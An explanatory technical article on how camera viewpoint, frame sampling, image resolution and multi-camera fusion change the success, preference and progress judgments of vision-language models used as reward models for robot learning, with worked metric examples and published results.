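# How camera angle, frame sampling and rendering change vision-language models' judgments of robots

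## How does a vision-language model judge a robot, and what does it see?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text or with a score. Examples include the models behind chat assistants that accept photographs, and smaller models that robotics groups have trained further on recordings of robot arms. To use a VLM as a judge, roboticists give it an instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and a recording of a robot's attempt, and the model returns a verdict. Because the verdict is based on images, it can change when somebody moves the camera, gives the model fewer video frames, shrinks the images or replaces a real scene with a simulated one, even if the robot's behavior stays the same.

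These verdicts are needed mainly for robot learning. A robot's policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt or step, which can be based on such a verdict. Training then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behavior, lists further uses: filtering demonstrations before pre-training, ranking candidate actions while the robot runs, and scoring policies on videos generated by a world model, a network that predicts what would happen next.

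A simulator stores the position of every object, so a line of code can often compute the reward by testing whether the final state meets the goal. Without such a record on a physical workbench, researchers have either labeled episodes by hand or written reward functions and tuned them through long trial and error (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). *FailBench*, a benchmark for VLM judges, notes that one experiment can yield hundreds or thousands of attempts (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), so watching them all is expensive. A VLM costs little per query and can in principle judge any task that can be described in a sentence.

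Human verdicts best reflect what a robot's task was meant to achieve, but they are expensive and sparse. A learned judge costs less and can give a verdict at every moment, but its credibility depends on how well it generalizes beyond its training data, a limitation that the title of the survey by Wan and colleagues points to. Moving the camera is one of the most common ways to take the judge outside that data.

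### Three kinds of judgment

A success label is a yes-or-no answer to whether the robot completed the instructed task. A prompt might read: "The robot was told to pull the drawer out. Here is the recording. Did it succeed? Answer yes or no." The model then answers "Yes." Some methods skip the written answer. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TOPReward, which asks an off-the-shelf VLM "does the trajectory complete the task?" and uses the log-likelihood of the word "true" as the reward.

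A preference label marks the better of two attempts or images. For example, a model might be asked, "Both recordings show a robot trying to put the marker in the pen holder. Which does it better, the first or the second?" and answer, "The second." Comparisons help most with bad attempts. If the robot lifts the marker, drops it and nudges it sideways, nobody can easily say what percentage of the task it has done, but most people could say whether that is better than never touching the marker.

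A progress estimate is a number, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, that represents how much of the task is done at a given frame. For example, the prompt might be "These five frames come from one attempt to fold a towel. For each, estimate what percentage of the task is complete," and the answer might be "0, 30, 20, 60, 90." GVL, a 2024 method, shuffles the frames so that the model cannot simply count upward.

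A score of 0.6 may be a probability of success, the share of the task completed, or a preference score that is meaningful only when compared with another attempt's. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods into five families by what their outputs measure. Three of the families match the judgments above. The other two cover estimates relative to the execution, such as the seconds still needed, and models that give several kinds of output at once.

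The effect of a new camera angle also depends on the kind of judgment. A small shift in the model's confidence can flip a success label near the threshold, while a progress estimate would move by a few points. A preference between two attempts filmed from the same angle may not change at all if the new angle shifts both scores similarly.

### Robometer and RoboReward

A reward model is one whose output serves as the reward. Two such models, both built on Alibaba's open VLM Qwen3-VL, appear in much of the work on cameras and frames.

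RoboReward comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It takes a recording and an instruction and gives one grade for the final state. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and a 5 means the robot met every requirement. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos. They either changed the instruction (a robot that put a pepper in a pot has failed to put it on the shelf) or cut the video short so that the task looked unfinished. The training set holds 45,072 pairs of episode and grade, and people checked the examples in the 2,831-episode test set. The recordings mix outside views with views from the robot itself, but neither method of creating failures shows the model the same ending from a different camera angle.

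Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, gives all three kinds of judgment. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failures. The model reads eight frames per video. An extra learned token follows each frame, and a small network converts the model's internal state at that token into a progress estimate and a success probability. Each token can draw only on the current and earlier frames. When the model compares two videos, one more token at the end of the input yields the preference. Both videos have eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

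For a successful demonstration, Robometer's training target for progress at frame *t* of *T* is *t*/*T*, so the halfway frame counts as half done. The training data also includes stretches of video played backward with decreasing targets, to teach the model that progress can fall. When a video is paired with the wrong instruction, the target is zero throughout.

### From the camera to the verdict

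For example, a 20-second recording of a robot arm whose task is to put a bunch of grapes into a box contains 600 images at 30 frames per second.

The choice of camera sets the viewpoint. A fixed camera stands apart from the robot and usually shows the whole table. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm and moves with the gripper, so it shows the fingers up close but often misses everything else. The field of view, the angle of the scene that a camera takes in, affects how large the grapes appear. Anything the arm hides is missing from the image, and later processing can only estimate it. A simulator draws its images from a geometric model of the scene. These images, called renders, differ from a physical camera's images in their surfaces, shadows and noise, even where the geometry matches.

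Next, a person or a program picks frames from the recording. For models that cannot take video directly, Navasardyan and colleagues used 32 evenly spaced stills, which for this recording means one about every 0.65 seconds. Lee and colleagues sampled one frame per second when they had another VLM check their training labels. Robometer uses eight frames for the whole clip, which puts them almost three seconds apart. If the grapes slip and the gripper catches them again within half a second, all three schemes can miss it. When Robometer supplies a reward at every moment, it goes back over the recording up to that moment each time. It always keeps the first and current frames, but the gaps between frames widen as the attempt goes on.

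Frames lose detail when the software resizes them. Sizes vary between models, but suppose, for example, that the camera records 1,280 by 720 pixels and the software shrinks each frame to 448 by 252. A 30-pixel gap between the grapes and the gripper's fingers is now about 10 pixels wide. The model's vision encoder then cuts the frame into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called an image token. With patches of 28 pixels a side, the frame becomes 144 tokens, and the gap on which the verdict depends takes up part of one or two of them. Navasardyan and colleagues point to this problem in real recordings, where only a few dozen pixels in a shot of the entire workspace show whether a peg is seated or the jaws are closed.

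Processing more tokens takes more computing time. In this example, 32 small frames from one camera make about 4,600 tokens, and 32 from each of three cameras make about 13,800. One camera's 32 frames at full size would make nearly 40,000. Extra views, extra frames and finer detail all add tokens to a limited total, so published systems rarely have all three, and an experimenter who adds cameras may have to use fewer frames.

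Finally, the language part of the model processes the image tokens together with the instruction and outputs a word, a probability or a number. A rule outside the model then uses this output. For example, if a filter keeps every attempt that scores above 0.5, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the outcome, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.80 does not. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates requires only their order, whereas a policy that trains on the scores will exploit the scores' actual values.

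### Missing evidence and inconsistent reading

If the verdict on one attempt flips from "failure" to "success" when the camera moves, the change could have two different explanations, which people easily confuse.

A model may judge the same attempt differently from new images for two reasons. The first is missing evidence. From the new camera position, the gripper may block the grapes, or a gap may be hidden because it lies along the line of sight. The model may also not have received the frame in which the grapes fell. Nobody could judge the attempt properly from those images, so a better model would not help much. The second is inconsistent reading. The new images still show enough to judge the attempt, but the model interprets them differently.

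In an example from Navasardyan and colleagues, a robot's gripper never closes, but from one camera it appears to be holding grapes. Two other cameras show the grapes still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". It would have lacked evidence if it had received only the misleading view, but here it failed to reconcile the views it had. This is a single hand-picked example from an inspection that followed no fixed protocol, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often.

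When the images lack the evidence needed to judge the robot, the solution is to add another camera, a closer crop or more frames around the decisive moment. If the model instead reads the same evidence inconsistently, it has to be made consistent, for instance by training it on the same moment from many angles with the same target each time. This training can do harm if it demands the same confident answer from a blocked view as from a clear one, because the model then has to guess from what usually happens, which in robot datasets is success. The target for a blocked view should be "cannot tell".

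Most of the outputs described above do not allow that answer. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested for it with RRM-Bench-1K, which contains 1,117 videos of real robots filmed by up to three cameras, with labels for whether each view suffices to judge the task. One test shows the same execution with a sufficient set of views and with a reduced set. None of the 27 evaluators signaled that the decisive view was missing. A verdict without evidence therefore looks like any other, and whoever runs the system has to find out separately which of the two problems it has. The easiest check is to give a person exactly the images the model received, at the same size, and ask for a judgment.

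### The measures

Balanced accuracy is the usual measure for success labels. It is the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50 however lopsided the data. Navasardyan and colleagues give a striking example with RoboFAC-7B, a VLM built for detecting robot failures. On 30 failures and 30 successes it called all 30 failures correctly but recognized only 2 of the successes:

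balanced accuracy = ½ (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.533

The model's developers reported a plain accuracy of 0.806. Their test set had 960 failures and 244 successes, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 0.797.

Value-order correlation (VOC) scores progress estimates by their rank correlation, from -1 to 1, with the true order of the frames. In the towel example, the model's estimates for five frames in order of time were 0, 30, 20, 60 and 90. These estimates rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two frames are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the usual formula for rank correlation gives 1 - 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9. Kendall's tau is instead based on pairs of frames. The model orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and one wrongly, so tau is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8.

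Published figures for VOC and Kendall's tau are not always comparable. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compute VOC as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes the size of the steps into account and would give 0.94 here. They use Kendall's tau on whole attempts, to measure how closely the final rewards rank failed, half-successful and successful attempts in the true order.

Neither version of VOC measures whether a model understands the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues observe that any score that rises with time will pass, so reporting the elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on successful demonstrations. In Robometer's ablations, a variant trained only on progress targets reached a VOC of 0.93 on unfamiliar recordings, and the full model, also trained on comparisons and failed attempts, reached 0.94. But when ranking whole attempts, the variant scored 0.31 and the full model 0.64.

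Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between estimated and true progress. If the towel's true progress was 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the estimates are off by 0, 5, 30, 15 and 10 points, which gives an MAE of 12, or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues apply the same measure to their grades from 1 to 5, where an MAE below 1 means the model is off by less than one grade on average. The larger RoboReward model had an MAE of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 VLMs they tested.

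Suppose a second camera films the towel and the model halves every estimate, to 0, 15, 10, 30 and 45. The order is the same, so VOC and Kendall's tau stay at 0.9 and 0.8, but the MAE rises from 12 to 30. Someone who measured only ordering would conclude that the model is robust to the new viewpoint, but a robot that is rewarded only when the estimate reaches 80 would receive no reward.

Cross-view spread measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of a model's estimates for the same moment seen from different cameras. For estimates of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61, the mean is about 0.53 and the spread, dividing by the number of cameras, is about 0.08. Spread can be computed without knowing the true answer, but for the same reason a model that answers 0.5 to everything gets a spread of zero. A high spread also doesn't show whether a camera's view contains too little information or the model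 misreads a good view. *AnyviewMeter* (2026), which adapts Robometer to take camera geometry and several views into account, uses spread along with MAE and Kendall's tau. It is much harder for a poor model to score well on all three than on any one of them.

### FailBench

FailBench is the broadest test of success labels so far. Navasardyan and colleagues screened roughly 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14, twelve from real robots and two from simulators. From these they drew 2,197 attempts, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. The labels come from the people or simulators that produced the recordings. The team inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced those whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, while a policy was running or a person was steering the arm. The rest were staged, constructed afterward,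 or of undocumented origin.

Thirteen detectors then judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Six are general-purpose VLMs, two were trained for robot work in general, and five were built specifically to detect robot failures. Each ran with its developers' prompt and settings where available. The best, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 (0.76 on the real sources and 0.77 on the simulated ones), or roughly one wrong judgment in four. The mean excludes one of the fourteen sources, which contains only failures and so has no balanced accuracy. In a separate run, cropping the images raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by about two points.

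The judges behind that figure worked with whatever pictures each source supplied. Eight of the fourteen sources supply a single view, three supply two, and three supply three. Five include a wrist camera. Two offer only a start and an end frame, because their creators published nothing else, and both simulated sources have one outside view. But the sources also differ in robot, task and standards for success, so a gap between two of them could come from any of these. To isolate the camera's effect, an experimenter has to film one attempt from several positions at once, or render it again from a new angle, and compare the verdicts.

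## How much does the angle of a single camera change the judgment?

In published tests, the effect of moving a single camera has ranged from no change in the error of a model's progress estimates to slightly more than double the error. Part of this effect is independent of the model, because the same robot movement covers many pixels from one side and almost none from another.

### What one view can show

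A simple camera model, which ignores lens distortion, puts an object *X* meters to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* meters away at *f* · *X*/*Z* pixels from the middle of the image. The focal length *f*, here in pixels, follows from the image width and the field of view:

*f* = (width / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)

For an image 256 pixels wide and a field of view of 60 degrees, *f* is 128 / tan 30°, or about 222 pixels.

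Suppose a cube stands 1 m from this camera and the robot pushes it 5 cm sideways. The cube moves 222 × 0.05 / 1, or about 11 pixels. If the cube instead starts 10 cm to one side of the camera's axis and the robot pushes it 5 cm straight toward the camera, its distance from the middle of the image grows from 22.2 to 23.3 pixels, a shift of about 1. A 4 cm cube would also look slightly wider, growing from 8.9 to 9.3 pixels. At this image size, Robometer's vision encoder produces an 8 by 8 grid of tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so the first push moves the cube by a third of a token's width and the second by about a thirtieth.

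Narrowing the field of view enlarges everything in the image. At 30 degrees, the focal length is 478 pixels and the sideways push covers 24 pixels, but at a distance of 1 m the image shows 54 cm of the table instead of 115 cm.

Depth can also make a failure look like a success. *AnyviewMeter* gives the example of a cube on top of another cube, which can look much like a cube standing behind it. If the cubes are 4 cm wide and the camera looks down at 30 degrees from about 1 m away, a cube on the table 7 cm behind the first lies on the same line of sight as a cube on top of it. The cube on the table is 8 cm farther from the camera than the stacked one, so it appears 8.2 pixels wide instead of 8.9. The success label for "stack the cubes" then depends on a difference of less than one pixel, unless a shadow or an edge distinguishes the two cases. If the camera looks down more steeply than about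 45 degrees, the two cases no longer look alike, because a second cube on the table would have to overlap the first to line up with the stacked position.

A single camera's view can also be blocked, usually by the robot's own arm. This is common on real robots even when nobody has deliberately chosen a bad camera. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that more than a third of the single views in RRM-Bench-1K gave only partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. Most of those gave partial evidence, and views with insufficient evidence were rare.

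### Models without extra training

Many users take a VLM as it comes and prompt it, without training it on their task or cameras. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of camera angle using recordings of real robots that people had steered by hand. Each model received a demonstration as a series of key frames, each marked with its percentage of progress, plus one frame from another moment, and had to estimate the progress at that moment. The extra frame came from the same camera as the demonstration in one half of the comparison and from a different camera in the other half. The table gives the error for some of the models (lower is better).

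| Model | Same camera | Different camera |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 |
| ProgressLM-3B-RL (trained for this task) | 10.3 | 15.2 |

With a new camera angle, the error rose for 12 of the 13 zero-shot models, with a median rise of about 6 points. Among the older Qwen models, the larger ones also got worse. GPT-5 still ordered the frames well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in both conditions, so the new angle only made the values it assigned less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also became much worse at ordering the frames, and its rank correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.29.

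Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to find the closest key frame first and reason from it. With a different camera, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's error from 45.7 to 33.0, but with the same camera it raised the error from 21.4 to 27.6. GPT-5's error barely changed. Training helped more than the prompt did. ProgressLM-3B-RL, a small model trained on 45,000 examples from other tasks, had the lowest error with both the same camera and a different one, although its error was also about 5 points higher with a different camera. It wrongly called 11.7% of the answerable questions unanswerable with a different camera, compared with 0.1% with the same camera.

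These numbers probably overstate the problem for a judge that works from an instruction alone, because it has no demonstration to compare with the frame. A model that compares pictures by resemblance will struggle when the demonstration and the frame are filmed from different sides, even if both cameras show everything.

Camera view also affects newer models. RRM-Bench-1K tests whether a model's output correctly shows progress rising or falling in each one-second step of a recording. The models tested include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from 2026. When Liang, Lin and colleagues replaced a sufficient view with a reduced view of the same execution, nearly every model's score fell.

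When the camera view did not show whether the robot was making progress, most models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress, and scored about as well as a program that always answers "rising". General-purpose VLMs that received the whole sequence kept their estimates almost constant. Constant estimates are less misleading, but a downstream filter would treat them as no progress.

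### Fine-tuning on some angles and testing on others

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples close to its intended use. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) describes an early fine-tuned success detector, which combined the VLM Flamingo with human labels and beat purpose-built reward models under visual changes absent from its training. That result covers visual change in general, so isolating the effect of camera angle requires views of the same attempt from many cameras and a reliable record of its true progress, which is easiest to get in a simulator.

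*AnyviewMeter* uses four tasks from the ManiSkill simulator: picking up a cube (PickCube), pushing one (PushCube), stacking one on another (StackCube) and inserting a peg into a hole from the side (PegInsertionSide). It uses 600 attempts per task, made up of 360 successes, 120 failures and 120 attempts with a mistake and a recovery. It sets aside 120 of the 600 for testing. The training cameras stood in a half circle around the workspace, up to 90 degrees to either side of a central direction, and looked down at angles between 5 and 50 degrees.

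Of the 17 test cameras, four stand inside the training half circle, four at its edge and four farther around. The last two groups are between 1 and 61 degrees outside the trained range. Four more cameras have a narrower field of view, 26 to 32 degrees, and one is a fixed reference camera. The developers started from Robometer and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on images alone. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added weights and the part that outputs progress.

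The table shows the MAE of progress estimates from one camera, for the original Robometer and the fine-tuned copies.

| Task | Model | Seen angles | Edge | Far | Narrow field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | original | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| PickCube | fine-tuned | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| PushCube | original | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| PushCube | fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
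| StackCube | original | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
| StackCube | fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| PegInsertionSide | original | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.168 |
| PegInsertionSide | fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

The original Robometer model's error hardly depends on the angle, but only because it is large from every angle. If true progress were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would give an MAE of 0.25, and Robometer's errors lie on both sides of that. Its predictions do partly follow the correct order, with Kendall's tau between 0.44 and 0.59. The "seen" and "far" labels don't apply to this model because it was not trained on any of these cameras.

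Fine-tuning lowers the error in every cell of the table, but for two tasks it also makes the error depend on the camera angle. Between seen and far angles, PushCube's error more than doubles, from 0.074 to 0.163, and PegInsertionSide's nearly doubles, from 0.059 to 0.112. Tau also falls, from 0.82 to 0.71 for PushCube and from 0.78 to 0.69 for PegInsertionSide. The fine-tuned copies do better at far angles than the original, so fine-tuning on a limited set of cameras still helps. But an error of 0.07 measured on the training cameras may not hold after the camera moves.

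With the narrower field of view, the models' judgments are slightly worse on PickCube and slightly better on PegInsertionSide, perhaps because the peg and the hole take up more pixels.

### Why PickCube and StackCube do not get worse

On PickCube, the error is slightly lower at far angles than at seen ones, and on StackCube it also barely changes with angle. The developers don't explain why.

One possible explanation is the direction of movement. If the robot always pushes the cube roughly the same way across the table, a camera on the opposite side shows it moving left instead of right, or away from the camera instead of toward it. Cameras outside the training half circle therefore record image movements that no training camera recorded. A lifted cube, however, moves up the image from every side. PushCube and PegInsertionSide depend on horizontal movement, while PickCube and StackCube depend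 at least partly on lifting, so this difference would produce the pattern in the table.

Another possible explanation is that whatever limits the model on PickCube and StackCube matters more than the angle, since these tasks also have the largest errors at seen angles. Giving the model a second camera view along with the first cuts PickCube's far-angle error to about a third, which suggests that any single view of this task is missing information. Reversing the direction of the push in half of the training attempts could separate the two explanations. If direction is the cause, the extra error at far angles should shrink.

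Small differences in the table, such as 0.01 in either direction, deserve little weight because each group has only four cameras and each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run. Camera angles also differ between tasks, with seen-angle cameras looking down at 20 to 36 degrees in PickCube but at 36 to 43 degrees in PegInsertionSide. The developers chose the best version of each model partly by its error on separate attempts recorded by the edge and far camera groups. Someone without recordings from the new angle can't do that and might get worse results at far angles than the table shows. The doubling for PushCube is large enough to take seriously despite these limitations.

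### Telling the model where the camera is

With images alone, the model has to infer the camera's position from how the scene looks. *AnyviewMeter* supplies the position as an extra input. This requires a calibrated camera, one whose focal length, position and orientation have been measured.

For each image token, the software computes the ray from the camera through the token's center into the scene and describes it with six numbers called Plücker coordinates. Three give the direction *d*, and the other three give the moment *m* = *c* × *d*, the cross product of the camera's position *c* and the direction. Two cameras pointing the same way from different places have the same *d*, so the moment is needed to tell their rays apart. For example, two horizontal rays with direction (1, 0, 0), from cameras 1 m and 0.5 m above the origin, have moments (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). The length of the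 moment is the distance from the origin to the ray.

A small network turns the six numbers into a vector of the same length as the token, and the model adds this vector to the token. The network's output starts at zero, so at the start of training the model behaves exactly like the original Robometer. The rays then gain influence only as far as they reduce the error.

A ray does not give the distance to an object, but it can still help with one camera, because a cube resting on the table must be where the ray meets the tabletop. If the arm blocks the cube, the ray passes through the arm and adds nothing. In the terms of the previous section, rays can reduce inconsistent reading but cannot supply missing evidence.

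The developers compared fine-tuning with and without rays on PickCube, using one camera and the same number of training steps. Adding rays lowered the MAE by 27.0% at seen angles, 14.8% at the edge, 13.9% at far angles and 21.2% with the narrow field of view (from 0.117 to 0.092). The model's answers for the same moment also varied less between cameras, with a cross-view spread of 0.034 to 0.048 with rays and 0.041 to 0.057 without.

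These gains are useful, but they are no larger at unseen angles than at seen ones. If the rays mainly helped the model correct for the camera's position, the gains should be larger at unseen angles. The model with rays does slightly worse at new angles, with errors of roughly 0.078 at seen angles, 0.090 at the edge and 0.085 at far angles, while the model without rays does no worse. PickCube is also a poor task for this test because a new angle did not hurt the image-only model there. The published one-camera comparison leaves out PushCube and PegInsertionSide, where a new angle had doubled the error. The developers have not yet measured how much an inaccurate calibration would increase the error.

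### Training an image encoder to ignore the camera

Another approach is to remove the camera's influence from the model's internal description of the image. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards based on CLIP, an older kind of VLM that does not answer questions. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is high when the image fits the sentence.

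Zhou and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings for images of five tasks in the simulated benchmark Meta-World, each seen from three viewpoints. The embeddings clustered by viewpoint, but a useful reward would need them to cluster by task. The researchers then switched the camera at random every five steps in a recording of a robot doing a task correctly. The original CLIP reward jumped up and down with the camera, even though the robot's behavior stayed the same.

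Their remedy uses 500 images, made by rendering the same simulated moments from several camera positions. Two copies of CLIP's image encoder process each image. One produces a scene code, meant to describe the robot and objects, and the other produces a view code, meant to describe the camera. A third network, the decoder, generates an image from one code of each kind. During training, the decoder receives the scene code from one image and the view code from another, and must produce the first scene from the second camera. This works only if the scene code holds no information about the camera. The team also trains the scene encoder to give the same moment the same code from every camera position, and keeps the codes matched to CLIP's text embeddings. Afterward the team discards the view encoder and bases the reward on the scene encoder alone.

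When Zhou and colleagues repeated the camera-switching test, the new reward stayed steady and followed the task. They show this as curves but give no numerical measure, so the improvement is hard to compare with other work. The training also requires the same code for a blocked view as for a clear one, which carries the risk of guessing described in the previous section.

Zhou and colleagues also trained robots with the new reward under three camera positions, on two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer. Final success rates were high from all three. The policy in these experiments gets the simulator's record of positions and no images, so the camera can affect only the reward. The test is easy, though, because the policy also receives a reward of 1 from the simulator whenever it succeeds, which no camera can distort. The camera-based reward is added to this with a weight of 0.05.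 The published comparison does not include the original CLIP encoder under the same three cameras, though in a separate experiment robots learned worse without the retrained encoder. All of these experiments were in simulation, and the paper leaves real-world use to future work.

### Wrist camera or fixed camera

Switching between the fixed camera and the wrist camera is the largest change of angle most laboratories can make. The two published comparisons differ on how much this matters.

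*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) tested zero-shot models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, on 543 videos from simulated kitchens. It compared three ways of prompting. Its own method splits the task into smaller steps and gives the model at most three frames at a time, GVL shuffles the frames, and the third method gives all frames in order. All three worked best with the wrist camera. With a fixed camera to the left or right of the robot, far enough away to show the whole arm, the progress estimates matched the true progress less well and the models made more false statements about what was happening. The paper shows the drop in charts without printed values. Schroeder and colleagues think this was probably because the object or the gripper was sometimes hidden. They call their method robust to the camera view. It did better than the other two from every camera, but its results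 also got worse with the side cameras.

Some of the wrist camera's advantage may come from the definition of progress. The true progress values are based partly on the distance between the gripper and the object, which a wrist camera films from close up.

*AnyviewMeter* found almost no difference between a fixed camera and a wrist camera on a real robot. The cameras recorded a Franka Panda arm as it put a cup on a plate of the same color, picked up a cup, and stacked one cup on another. The developers fine-tuned Robometer on images from both cameras, then tested it on each camera alone. Its MAE was 0.104 with the fixed camera and 0.107 with the wrist camera, and the gap was at most 0.004 on any task. Tau was 0.849 and 0.844, respectively.

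Training on both views may have closed an earlier gap between them, but the developers report the untuned model's results on these tasks only as an average over the two cameras, so it is unclear whether there was one. Their recordings also contain only successful demonstrations, 46 of them in the test set, and they define true progress as the time elapsed. To check that the model was not simply counting frames, they added versions that run backward, freeze, or step back and resume. But none of the clips show the robot dropping a cup or putting it down beside the plate, and a fixed camera could still show such a cup after it had left the wrist camera's view.

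## Do more cameras help, and how should their images be combined?

In most published tests, models judge robots better with images from two cameras than with images from one. The gain depends on how the software combines the images, and a bad combination can cancel it or make the judgments worse.

With late fusion, the model judges each camera's recording separately, and a formula, usually an average, combines the judgments. With joint input, the model receives all the cameras' images at once and gives one judgment. Late fusion needs no retraining and works with any model that accepts a single video. Joint input lets the model compare the images before answering, but each query contains more tokens, and the model must be able to relate one view to another.

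### What averaging does to a good view

Suppose a robot lifts a cube, and its true progress at five moments is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. One camera has a clear view, and from its images the model estimates these values correctly. The arm blocks the other camera's view, and from those images the model answers 50 every time. Averaging the two cameras' estimates gives 25, 37.5, 50, 62.5 and 75. These are still in the correct order, but the MAE rises from 0 to 15, and a robot rewarded only for estimates above 80 gets no reward for finishing the task.

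If the model instead mistakes the arm's movements for the cube's, the blocked camera might produce 60, 50, 70, 30 and 20. The averages are then 30, 37.5, 60, 52.5 and 60, which are in the wrong order and have an MAE of 23.

Averaging the model's judgments from two cameras is more accurate than using the better camera alone only if the other camera's errors are not too much larger. Let *a* be the root-mean-square error from the better camera and *b* the root-mean-square error from the worse one. If the errors are independent, the average has a root-mean-square error of ½√(*a*² + *b*²), which is smaller than *a* only if *b* is less than √3 (about 1.7) times *a*. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times *a*. Some correlation is likely, because the same model judges both recordings and will often make the same mistake on both.

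*AnyviewMeter* tested the original Robometer on 30 PickCube attempts filmed by five cameras. The best single camera gave a correlation of 0.788. Averaging its estimates with the worst camera's lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging the estimates from all five gave 0.501. If the worst camera had always produced the same estimate, including it would not have changed the correlation within an attempt, so its estimates must have changed in misleading ways.

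Pairing the best camera with the worst is close to the worst case for averaging. In their larger test, the developers paired each test camera with the same reference camera. Compared with using the test camera alone, averaging the two raised Kendall's tau for every task and every group of cameras, both for the original Robometer and for the fine-tuned copies, but had mixed effects on MAE. The developers do not report results for the reference camera alone, so averaging may still have done worse than using only that camera.

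On PegInsertionSide, weighting the cameras equally gave a correlation of 0.743, while giving more weight to cameras with better visibility gave 0.646. One possible reason is that a camera can show the whole peg without showing its motion clearly. If the camera looks along the direction in which the peg moves, the insertion changes almost no pixels.

### How joint input works in AnyviewMeter

The two-camera version of *AnyviewMeter* puts both recordings into one sequence. Robometer's language part is a transformer, a network that updates each token with information from other tokens. A table called the attention mask determines which tokens each token can use information from.

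The software first interleaves the frames. With cameras A and B, the sequence runs A1, B1, A2, B2 and so on, where the number marks when the frame was recorded. A progress token follows each frame.

Robometer's ordinary mask, which hides everything later in the sequence, suits a single camera. With two cameras, the model can use frame A2 when processing B2, but not B2 when processing A2, because A2 comes first in the sequence. If the arm blocks camera A, the model processes A2 without the clear picture that camera B took at the same instant.

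The developers therefore changed the mask so that each token can draw on all tokens from the same instant or earlier, but not on later ones. They call this synchronous block attention. The one exception is that a frame's image tokens cannot draw on that frame's own progress token, which only summarizes the same frame. The only progress token they can use from that instant is therefore the other camera's.

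The model reads its estimate from the last camera's progress token, which has drawn on both views. The new mask adds no trainable weights. Camera order can still affect the result because each token encodes its position in the sequence. Training one task's model for the full 24,000 steps took about 3.6 hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

The table shows the MAE at the far camera angles, where errors for PushCube and PegInsertionSide were largest in the previous section's tests. The first two columns of results come from Robometer fine-tuned on images from single cameras.

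| Task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, joint input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| PushCube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| StackCube | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Joint input had 41% to 69% lower error than late fusion across all tasks and camera groups. It also ordered the frames better in 14 of the 16 task and camera group combinations, and about equally well in the other two.

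Joint input also removed most of the dependence on camera angle. For PushCube, the error rose only from 0.033 at seen angles to 0.043 at far ones, while with one camera it more than doubled. But the second camera stayed in the same place in every test, so a model that relied mostly on this reference camera would look just as robust. Ruling this out would require testing the reference camera alone or moving both cameras at once.

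### Which part of the method lowers the error

The joint model differs from late fusion in several ways at once. It gets both recordings together, uses the new mask and receives camera rays, the numerical descriptions of viewing direction and position introduced in the previous section. On PickCube at far angles, the published runs allow a breakdown:

| Model | MAE |
|---|---|
| Late fusion, images only | 0.101 |
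| Joint input, images only, ordinary mask | 0.049 |
| Joint input, images only, new mask | 0.037 |
| Joint input, new mask and camera rays | 0.034 |

About three quarters of the total reduction in error comes from giving the model both recordings at once, even with the ordinary mask. Most of the rest comes with the new attention mask, but that run also had twice as many training steps as the one before it, so the mask's own effect may be smaller than the difference in the table. The rays lower the error by a further 10% here and by 10% to 14% across the camera groups, compared with 14% to 27% with a single camera.

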